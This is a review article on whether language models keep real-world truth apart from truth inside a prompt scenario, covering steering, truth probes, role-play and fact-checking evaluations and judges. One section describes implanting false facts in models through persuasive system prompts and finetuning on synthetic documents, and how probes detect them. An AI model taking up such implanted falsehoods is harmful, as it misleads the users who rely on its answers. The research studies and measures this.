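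### Turning the switch part of the way

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found such a direction with a simpler method that needs no instructions. They ran the model on plain questions, then on the same questions after false statements such as "The capital of France is Lyon," and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding the result to the model's activations pushes the model toward answering from memory, and subtracting it pushes the model toward answering from the prompt. The table shows the effect on questions with an altered passage, as the percentage of replies that contained only the answer from memory or only the answer from the passage.

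| Model | From memory, unsteered | From memory, steered to memory | From the passage, unsteered | From the passage, steered to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

On this dataset and a second one, the method beat Minder and colleagues' method for every model in both directions, sometimes by only a point or two. Gemma responded strongly, but steering Qwen toward memory added just 8 points, so the direction strongly influences the choice but doesn't fully control it. As Lou and colleagues gradually steered harder, the overall share of answers from each source changed smoothly, though individual replies could pass through a stage where the model mentioned both answers or hesitated between them.

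The direction comes from comparing prompts with and without a conflicting passage, so it might only reflect that a passage is present. Lou and colleagues checked this by building directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory or were unrelated to the question, and those directions had weaker effects.

They also applied the direction to tasks without a planted falsehood. Pushing models toward the prompt made them better at using retrieved documents, recalling earlier parts of long conversations and following explicit rules. The direction therefore seems to govern how much a model relies on its prompt in general. It wouldn't indicate whether the prompt is fiction. Pushing the model toward the prompt would make it more likely to answer "Lyon" both to the student who asks about real life and to a user who asks about the scenario.

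A switch between two sources is also too simple for questions that need both, such as where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy. Minder and colleagues found that their models did better when they could copy the answer from the context. For example, the models could follow a context that states "(5 + 1)/2 = 7" more easily than one that states "5 + 1 = 8", where they still had to do the division. The researchers call for datasets that require a model to combine the two sources, as judging truth in a scenario usually does.

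### Frodo and boiling water

A truth probe tests whether the model represents a statement as true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, including facts about the world, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", and facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

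In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and each also worked well on the other four. So a direction fitted only to facts about the real world can separate true statements about Frodo from false ones. The direction seems to track whether a statement is correct in the world it is about, rather than whether it is true in the real world. The test compared fictional truths with fictional falsehoods, so it doesn't show whether a true statement about Frodo scores as high as a true statement about the real world.

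The activations also contain information specific to particular kinds of truth. After removing the directions that the different kinds share, Ying and colleagues could still train probes that were accurate on one kind and close to chance on the rest. Llama therefore has some way to handle fictional truth separately from factual truth. In a smaller Llama, steering along the directions specific to one kind slightly raised the probability of right answers to factual questions relative to wrong ones, while steering along the shared direction slightly lowered it.

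The probes became unreliable when the prompt asked the model to pretend. Ying and colleagues told the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", then gave it true or false statements. They counted the false ones as honest responses because the user had asked for them. A probe that tracks literal truth would therefore score near 0, and one that tracks the user's request would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so the pretence seems to have disturbed what they measure without cleanly reversing it. A probe trained on every kind of statement, including these, did well on all of them.

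### A hundred statements about made-up cities

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how two kinds of statements with no real-world truth value affect a model's judgment of true ones. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" from a children's cartoon, come from known works. Synthetic statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", use invented names that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

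In the first of two experiments, they put 100 of these statements in a prompt and then asked whether a true statement, such as one placing Surat in India, was true, false or neither. They measured

retraction rate = true statements no longer called true / true statements called true before.

The table gives the median rate across 21 open models in two of the three subject areas.

| Statements added to the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
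|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Models seem better at keeping fiction out of their factual judgments when the fiction is familiar. Bikini Bottom is recognizably from a cartoon, but nothing marks Norminsk as fictional, so a model may treat it as an obscure real place.

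Dies and colleagues describe these retractions as unstable beliefs, which may be too strong. After 100 sentences like the Norminsk one, a reader might reasonably think the next question belongs with them and answer "neither", which counts as a retraction. Some of the affected statements were also already debatable, such as "A violin is a string." The prompt didn't specify whether the question was about the real world, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the original answers a short clarification would have restored.

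In the second experiment, the retraction rates were below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medical treatments and 8 percent for word definitions. The experiment retrained a probe with fictional or synthetic statements labeled as true, and checked whether the probe still recognized the real truths. It never showed the made-up statements to the model, whose activations were the same throughout. The low rates show that a probe can group statements about Bikini Bottom with the facts and still recognize true statements about Surat. They don't show whether the model's internal sense of truth would hold steady while it read 100 odd sentences, even if its answers changed.

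### What a conversation does to "factual"

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that, in four models, a statement moved toward "true" or "false" along a truth direction depending on the text before it. It also reports that irrelevant text had a sizeable effect.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied larger changes, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. (Lampinen also led the 2024 study of believable conclusions.) They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at that last word. A probe fitted to 90 percent of the questions then gave every answer a score, φ, for how factual it looked. To summarize a set of questions,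 they used a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)].

Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound (these numbers are invented). The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now places the wrong answer, "Yes", on the factual side. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher in total than the right ones across the whole set.

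The margin became negative when the researchers told the model "Today is opposite day" in a short prompt and gave two examples of reversed answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe may have been measuring which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which answer was factual. Chat models are trained to answer truthfully, so these are normally the same answer, but on opposite day they differ. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions and refitted the probe to find a direction that identifies the factual answer whether or not the model is supposed to give it.

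They then tested this sturdier direction on two long conversations. In one, which earlier researchers had published, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as though Gemma had written them, which it had not, then asked it about each conversation's topic and about unrelated facts. The next table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

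| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The margins followed the same pattern, staying clearly positive for general facts but becoming negative for the topic of each conversation. The chakra conversation is clearer evidence than the one about consciousness, because some philosophers would dispute that a denial of consciousness is the factual answer. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one.

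### A story moves it less than a role

Lampinen and colleagues also tried prompts in which a user asks for a story and the model supplies one. The margin for questions on the story's subject hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilization living inside the Sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and shares the tested model's name, but still much less than after the conversations.

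Gemma mostly keeps representing the real-world answer as factual when the text is plainly fiction, but not when the false claims appear as its own sincere statements in earlier turns. False content alone therefore doesn't explain the inversion, since a story can contain as many false sentences as a conversation about chakras.

The evidence is thin, since it comes from two stories and a few conversations that differ in more than whether they are fiction. In the stories, the model narrates in a single reply, while in the conversations it makes first-person claims over several turns with a user. Presenting the same chakra dialogue once as a real exchange and once as a scene from a play would isolate the effect of the fictional frame. It would also help to ask the model what is true in the story, since a model that largely ignored the story could also keep its real-world answers unchanged.

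The Lyon instruction falls between the two because it has no fictional frame, but the model also hasn't claimed anything yet. If the model has lied about Lyon in answer to several questions in one long chat, the findings suggest that a late question about real life would be harder to answer than an early one.

### A changed belief or a role

Lampinen and colleagues favor the interpretation that the probe picks up what the model's current character would hold to be true, rather than a change in what the model itself believes. In one of their tests, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the factual side of the direction switches with the speaker. Reversals at every turn are hard to explain as changes in the model's beliefs. Replaying another model's conversation also had about the same effect as holding a real one with Gemma, so the model didn't need to have reached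 the claims itself.

Some of their evidence fits the role-playing interpretation less well. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticizes them. If the model had just stopped playing the character, the margin should have returned to normal, but it recovered only partly and didn't become positive. The margin for general facts also shrank, though the model still answered about 95 percent of those questions correctly.

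Sturgeon and colleagues provide a more direct test, using prompts that tell Llama 3.3 70B to be a historical figure such as Charles Darwin in 1882. They compared two groups of false statements on the same topics: those Darwin's contemporaries would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible ether carries light, and those they would have rejected. When the model was in character, its truth scores fell by 0.91 for the believed falsehoods and 1.88 for the rejected ones. Darwin's beliefs thus affect where statements fall along the truth direction, but the falsehoods he would have believed stay on the false side. A separate direction, which distinguishes what the character would believe from what he wouldn't, is almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is some of the best evidence that a model can represent a character's opinions and the facts separately.

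Training a model to play a character can have a larger effect than prompting it to. The table shows how far three kinds of training moved false statements from the model's "false" level (0) toward its "true" level (1). It also shows how often the model still affirmed such a statement when told that many experts disagree, and how often it used the statement as a premise when answering a related question.

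| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer process designed to instill a character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row measures the shift on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the models' behavior clearly doesn't always match the changes in their internal representations. The second model defended its claims more often than the third, though its truth scores had moved less than half as far. The first often withdrew a claim while remaining in character.

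Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted role-play hardly affects the truth direction, while Lampinen and colleagues found that it can invert it. What came before the test may explain the difference. A prompt that describes Darwin doesn't contain the model's own endorsement of the ether, whereas Gemma's chakra conversation is full of endorsements of the claims under test. The two groups also used different models and fitted their probes differently. Nobody seems to have applied both methods to the same conversation.

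A purely behavioral definition of belief can't show whether a model keeps the two kinds of truth apart. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts any change in a model's stated beliefs or chosen actions as a shift in belief. By that standard, the model playing Darwin and a model that agrees to pretend Lyon is the capital of France have both changed their beliefs.

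### Facts from a prompt and facts from training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared false facts given to a model in its prompt with false facts taught to it in training. One of the 24 facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. To test training, they finetuned the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

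Both methods worked as long as nobody questioned the fact. When asked to write software for a smart oven, models of both kinds would set it to 450 °F. The results differed when the researchers challenged the fact. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. The next table covers only the trained models.

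| Kind of false fact | Example | Usually survived scrutiny? | Could a strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly |
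| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Mostly |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe, the first an ordinary truth probe trained on general knowledge. With either method, this probe usually classed the false fact as true and the real fact as false, except for the most glaring errors. A persuasive system prompt can therefore make a falsehood look true to a standard probe even though the model will abandon it when challenged. In the prompted models, the probe was evidently detecting something closer to "true as far as this conversation goes" than to real-world truth.

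For the strict probe, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and searched for one direction that separated true from false across all of them. They tested it each time on a fact left out of its training. The probe could generally identify the facts that came from prompts. It missed only the most plausible of the trained-in facts, mainly recent events about which the model had no earlier knowledge.

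The activations therefore still seem to contain the information that a prompted fact is false, even when the ordinary truth direction has reversed. The researchers found that part of the strict probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts rather like suppositions. Other parts responded to how normal or expected a text was, and the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A probe that relies on such traces can detect an implanted fact without showing that the model disbelieves it.

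### Accepting a claim and believing it

Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. A defense lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and build the whole case on it, while privately believing he is guilty. A model that takes "cakes bake at 450 °F" from its prompt, uses it in a recipe and drops it when asked for its real opinion behaves like the lawyer. Slocum and colleagues treat this as a shallow belief because they wanted to implant facts that last. But it is the right behavior for a model that has to work within a scenario and still answer truthfully about the real world.

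Their behavioral tests do not reliably distinguish acceptance from belief. A system prompt that flatly states an implausible fact can work as an instruction to play along, just as the Lyon sentence might. A model told to "Pretend that cakes bake at 450 °F" would presumably pass the tests with recipes and oven software too, but nobody would call the result a belief. The request to answer from first principles is also an instruction, so whether the model keeps or gives up the fact may depend on which instruction it follows rather than on what it believes.

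This problem is less serious for the trained models because their prompts contain no false statement to obey. But it remains, since finetuning on thousands of documents about hot ovens could also teach a model that it is supposed to talk as if the documents were right.

A harder test would set the claim against another aim of the model's training. Suppose a prompt states that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and a user then says he is about to cook some for his children. A model that was only playing along might warn him, while one that had taken the claim as fact would have no reason to. But the absence of a warning would be harder to interpret than a warning, because models sometimes stay in a role even when that leads to harmful answers.

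## How fact-checking evaluations measure the confusion

In most fact-checking evaluations, a model receives a claim, sometimes with evidence, and chooses a label such as true, false or no verdict. Researchers then compare its choice with the verdict of human fact-checkers.

Suppose an evaluation includes the claim that the capital of France is Lyon, and the company's instruction is still in the system prompt. If the model answers "true", nobody can tell whether it was wrong about the real capital, answered about the scenario, or judged only that the claim sounds plausible. The evaluation has no label for "true only in the scenario". Most evaluations don't include a scenario at all, so the confusion can't appear in them.

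### One claim, one verdict

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical fact-checking evaluation. It gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated, with the instruction "Fact check the following statements." The models could answer true, false or no verdict. The table shows the results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

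| Model | No verdict | Correct, of claims with a verdict | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o has the highest accuracy, but only because the calculation leaves out the claims it declined to judge. It judged fewer claims correctly than GPT-3.5 did. These models are old, but the same problem would affect a test with scenarios. If a scenario made a model decline to judge the claims it found hardest, its measured accuracy could rise.

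The labels also cause problems. Fact-checkers use many ratings, which Saju and colleagues reduced to five and then to two, counting "partly false/misleading" as false. A misleading claim can be literally true, so a model that correctly calls it true may lose a point. One item is an Italian heading that means "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". It makes no claim, but its recorded rating is "mostly true". The only sensible response is to give no verdict, which is what all five models did.

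A more serious problem is that models did well on claims they were unlikely to know about. Among the claims it judged, GPT-4o was right on 80.5 percent of those made after its training cutoff and 72.6 percent of those made earlier. In a follow-up with newer claims, it judged 917 of the 1,970 that concerned events after the cutoff, and was right on 83.5 percent of those 917. OpenAI may have trained the model on some later data, but Saju and colleagues suspect that the models partly judge claims by their style and plausibility. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that turn out to be false, so "false" is often a good guess. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows what is true in the real world.

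Huo and Full Fact tested chatbots on false news claims in August 2026. Their tests leave a similar gap, because a count of repeated falsehoods doesn't show whether a chatbot lacked the facts, trusted a bad search result, or took the question to be about the story rather than the real world.

### "Correct" according to a study

In some evaluations, the label refers to what a document says, not to real-world truth. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study it cites. The models could answer "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information". The more detailed of two prompts defines "Correct" to mean that the claim correctly represents the cited study.

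The researchers also asked the models to judge the claims from their own knowledge, without the study. They ran each prompt three times. The table shows how often the models chose "Incorrect", the expected answer for every claim.

| Model | Without the study | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% |
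| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% |

All three models rejected more of the false claims when they weren't given the study. The study may have made the claims look better supported than they were. The models may also have interpreted the question differently, since GPT-5 answered "Not Enough Information" 46.8 percent of the time with the short prompt.

The test can't show whether a model is judging if a claim is true or if it matches the study, because every claim is false and also misrepresents its study. A model could get full marks by ignoring the study and judging each claim from memory, even though the task is supposed to be about the study. To separate the two questions, the test would need true claims that misreport a study and false claims that accurately report a mistaken one. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that a model biased toward answering "Incorrect" would also score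 well.

Besides the verdicts, the researchers examined the models' explanations, breaking them into separate lines of argument. Only 19.0 percent of GPT-5's arguments matched one given by an expert, but about 82 percent of all its arguments, including most of the unmatched ones, passed the researchers' checks for soundness. Such explanations could help show which question a model was answering, but the models being tested also served on the panel that graded the explanations.

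### Asking about both worlds

A paired test gives the model the same scenario and claim twice and changes only the question. One version asks whether the claim is true in the real world, and the other asks whether it is true in the scenario. A claim can be true in both, only in the real world, only in the scenario, or in neither.

| Claim, with Lyon as the capital in the scenario | Real world | Scenario |
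|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | True | True |
| The capital of France is Lyon | False | True |
| The capital of France is Paris | True | False |
| Lyon stands on the river Loire | False | False |

The two claims about the capital reveal the confusion because their correct answers differ between the real world and the scenario. A model that always answers from memory, or always from the scenario, judges each claim correctly for only one world, so it gets neither pair fully right.

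If a test contained only claims like "The capital of France is Lyon", which are false in the real world but true in the scenario, a model could get every pair right without reading the claims. It would only have to answer "false" whenever it saw the words "real world" and "true" whenever it saw "scenario". This method gets only a quarter of the pairs right when the test has equal numbers of all four kinds of claim (true in both worlds, false in both, true only in the real world, and true only in the scenario). A model that always answers from the real world, or always from the scenario, still gets half of them right, because both worlds have the same answer for half the claims. Researchers should therefore report pair accuracy separately for each kind of claim.

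If a and b are the separate scores on the two questions, pair accuracy can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. It equals a + b − 1 when the model never gets both questions about the same claim wrong, because each error then makes a different pair incorrect.

When scores are low, the range can be too wide to be useful. Sun and colleagues came close to running a paired test. They gave models the same questions and passages under two instructions, to use only the passage or to use only their own belief, and published a separate score for each instruction. The table gives these scores, and the limits they imply, for passages that plausibly contradicted the model's belief.

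| Model | Right when told to use the passage | Right when told to use its own belief | Possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% | 25.7% | 0 to 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 48.5% | 0 to 47.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% | 11.9% | 0 to 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 18.4% | 0 to 18.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% | 31.6% | 0 to 16.0% |

The averages are consistent with Qwen2.5-7B following both instructions on nearly half the items or on none of them. The researchers could check the individual answers to find out which.

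FaithGap, which measures how faithfully models summarize documents they disagree with, also compares two conditions. But it changes the claim and keeps the instruction fixed, so it can't show whether a model responds to a change in the question.

### A worked example

Suppose a test contains 100 claims that are false in the real world and true in a scenario, and a model must answer "true" or "false" to both questions about each. These are its (invented) results:

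| | Scenario question right | Scenario question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world question right | 70 | 8 |
| Real-world question wrong | 15 | 7 |

The model answers 78 percent of the real-world questions and 85 percent of the scenario questions correctly. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly, is 70 percent. Given the two separate scores, it could only have been between 63 and 78 percent.

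The other three numbers show what kind of errors the model makes. It answered "true" both times on 15 claims, which is consistent with scenario intrusion, and "false" both times on 8, which is consistent with knowledge intrusion. On the remaining 7, it reversed the correct answers for the two worlds. Neither kind of intrusion explains those errors, but random variation or a misread question might.

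The 22 wrong answers about the real world don't prove that the scenario misled the model, because it may not have known those facts in the first place. To find out, the researchers ask the real-world questions again with the scenario removed. Suppose the model now gets 92 right. A comparison of the individual verdicts shows that adding the scenario changed 17 answers from "false" to "true" and 3 from "true" to "false". The flip rate is the share of real-world verdicts that change when the scenario is added:

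flip rate = (17 + 3) / 100 = 20 percent.

Accuracy fell by only 14 points, from 92 to 78 percent, because the changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### Verdicts that change on their own

Some of those 20 verdicts might have changed without any scenario. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers need to run the same prompt at least twice and count the changed verdicts before they can interpret a flip rate. If 8 of the 100 verdicts change between two identical runs, the flip rate of 20 percent is 12 percentage points above random variation.

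The ordinary variation can be large. Ghafoor and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same verdict on a claim in all three runs. With the full study and the detailed prompt, GPT-5 did so for only 72.6 percent of claims, even though the researchers had set its randomness close to the minimum. The verdicts on the other 27.4 percent changed at least once. When two of three verdicts agree and the third differs, two of the three possible comparisons between runs show a change. The average flip rate between two identical runs was therefore at least

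⅔ × 27.4 ≈ 18 percent.

With GPT-5 in this setting, a scenario that appeared to change 20 percent of the verdicts might have had almost no effect.

The baseline also depends on the prompt. When GPT-5 was given selected passages instead of the full study, its verdicts agreed across all three runs for 95.2 percent of claims, which implies a flip rate of at least 3 percent. A baseline measured with one prompt therefore can't be used for another. A low baseline also doesn't mean that a model is accurate. Given the full study and the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on each claim in every run, but it rejected fewer than half of the false claims.

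The direction of the changes helps distinguish scenario intrusion from chance. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, while scenario intrusion pushes verdicts toward the scenario. If each of the 20 changes in the worked example had an even chance of going either way, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur only about 0.3 percent of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

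*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how news reports affect models that act as fact-checkers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw three identical reports of a false claim instead of one, the share of claims it accepted rose from 64 to 76 percent. Of its 80 verdicts, 22 changed to "true" and 12 changed away from it. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time, so the rise could easily be noise. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2, 52 verdicts changed to "true" and none changed away from it.

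### The effect of wording alone

A claim's style can also affect how convincing it seems. To study this, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built a dataset called FrameRef in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They took 191,817 claims that earlier researchers had checked against Wikipedia and had a language model rewrite each one in five styles. For example, one rewrite of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" was "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." A second model removed rewrites that changed the main assertion.

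The model under test had to classify each claim as supported or refuted by the facts. The researchers finetuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary examples of this task. It gave false claims in their original wording an average probability of 53 percent of being supported. The average was 62 percent when the wording appealed to a consensus and 43 percent when it was sensationalist.

That is a 19-point range with no scenario involved, though this model did hardly better than guessing at the task. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the question slightly. One style begins "According to a widely recognized authority", which makes the sentence partly a report of what somebody said, and such a report can be true even when the claim is false.

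The untuned models in the study show why a test needs true claims as well as false ones. Mistral 7B accepted 88 percent of all claims, and Qwen2.5-14B accepted 25 percent. But when De Lima and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on true claims with its accuracy on false claims, the two models scored almost the same, 55.9 and 54.1 percent. A test with only false claims would make Qwen look much better than Mistral at resisting false scenarios, because Qwen rejects most claims.

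### When a good fact-checker must reject the premise

One recent method uses hypothetical assumptions to find out how much a model knows. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, wanted a fact-checking system to search the web only when the model needed help. They ask the model to give reasons on the assumption that a claim is true, and then on the assumption that it is false. Another model estimates how likely the two sets of reasons are to contradict each other, and the score is

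consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction.

They illustrate this with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that knows the subject is supposed to answer Canberra under both assumptions. Its two answers agree, so it gets a high score.

But the model has to reject the first assumption to get that score. If it instead accepted the premise and explained that Sydney became the capital because it was the largest city, it would contradict its second answer. With an average contradiction probability of 0.9, its consistency would be 0.1, even though it had learned the real capital. The method counts knowledge intrusion as evidence of knowledge, and it can score a model that reasons within the hypothetical as if it were uncertain of the facts.

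This matters little for the method's purpose. When a model is certain of its verdict but scores low on consistency, the system runs a search, so the usual result is an unnecessary search rather than a wrong verdict. Combining consistency with the probability the model assigns to its verdict also predicted its accuracy better than asking the model how confident it was. On one set of scientific claims, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy fell from 23.5 to 12.9 points. But the consistency score isn't a reliable measure of whether a model separates the real world from a scenario, because a model that does this well could score badly.

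### When the answer key is wrong

A test can't show whether a model distinguishes real-world truth from truth in a scenario if the model lacks the real-world answer. Researchers therefore often test for that knowledge first and drop the questions where it is missing. This filtering left Sun and colleagues with 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and only 177 for OLMo2-7B, so they effectively gave the two models different tests. OLMo2-7B's questions may have been unusually easy, since they were among the few for which it had a settled answer.

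The filter isn't perfect either. Sun and colleagues point out that models tend to agree with whatever answer a yes-or-no question proposes. Asking in several wordings only partly corrects for this. Even when the passage agreed with OLMo2-7B's supposed belief, the model chose that answer only slightly more than half the time. A fairer comparison would report each model's results both on its own questions and on the questions that every model passed.

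Reference answers also go out of date. Sun and colleagues used grading instructions that include an example question about the age of the world's oldest living person. The accepted answers are 115 and 117, and the sample response names Maria Branyas Morera, who died in August 2024. A model with newer information would name somebody else and could lose the point that a model with older information would get.

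Present-tense claims have the same problem. Saju and colleagues' dataset includes a statement from November 2020 that 2.7 million people in São Paulo were living on emergency aid payments. The prompt doesn't include the claim's date, so a model could reasonably judge it as a statement about the present.

In a test that supplies documents, an outdated answer key can make a correct answer look like scenario intrusion. If a document correctly reports a new president but the key still lists the old one, a model that answers from the document is marked wrong, as if it had repeated a false claim. Each answer in the key therefore needs a date, and the prompt needs to state the date the question refers to.

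### Judges that fact-check when they shouldn't

Many evaluations use another language model to grade free-text answers. This judge also has to keep truth in the scenario apart from real-world truth. If Lyon is the capital of France in the scenario, the judge must accept "Lyon" even though the real capital is Paris.

Sun and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o grades answers without fact-checking them. Its instructions began "Do not fact-check or rely on world knowledge" and told it to assume the reference answer was correct. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The accompanying passage said yes and recommended polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes." The model under test repeated the passage's advice, including the statement that most tooth pain can be treated at home. GPT-4o marked this answer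 incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two people's agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.90, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.79. If we assume that chance agreement was 40 percent, these values correspond to agreement on about 94 and 87 percent of the answers, a difference of roughly three answers in 50. The sample is small, and some disagreements may not have come from the judge's own knowledge. In the toothache case, GPT-4o may have objected more to the danger than to the falsehood. The researchers were still concerned enough about the problem to use multiple-choice questions, which a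 program can score, for most of their main tests.

In a paired test, a judge like this would reject some correct answers about the scenario because they are false in the real world, but it would have no such reason to reject correct answers about the real world. The judge's errors would then look like knowledge intrusion in the model under test.

### Judges that count copies

A judge can also err the other way, by accepting whatever the text it is given says. Metales and colleagues showed this with 80 false claims about invented people, such as one about where Ta Tasken was born. They told each judge that it was a careful fact-checker and asked whether each claim was true. Without any news report, the judges accepted at most 1 percent of the claims. The next table shows how many they accepted after reading reports that repeated the claims.

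| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of the same text are no better evidence than one, but Llama and phi4 treated them as much stronger, even with a note identifying all three reports as reprints of a single wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note, perhaps too strongly. It accepted 64 percent of the claims when given one report, but none when given three reports with the note. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

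Calling these claims "false" is partly a convention. The researchers also wrote "true" claims about invented people, and the judges accepted those at nearly the same rates, since nothing outside the reports distinguished the two. The best answer to either kind is that there isn't enough evidence. When the researchers added "Unsure" as an option, phi4 chose it for 68 percent of the false claims after one report but for only 4 percent after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 89 and 41 percent.

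The extra label also changed how many claims the judges accepted after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 64 to 11 percent, but phi4's rose from 21 to 33 percent. An evaluation that forces a choice between true and false therefore isn't comparable with one that allows doubt, and it can be stricter or more lenient depending on the model.

Knowing the facts only partly protects judges from accepting false claims. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradict well-known facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 6 percent of these without a report, 31 percent with three copies of a report, and 51 percent with three differently worded reports. This is scenario intrusion if the judge is supposed to determine real-world truth.

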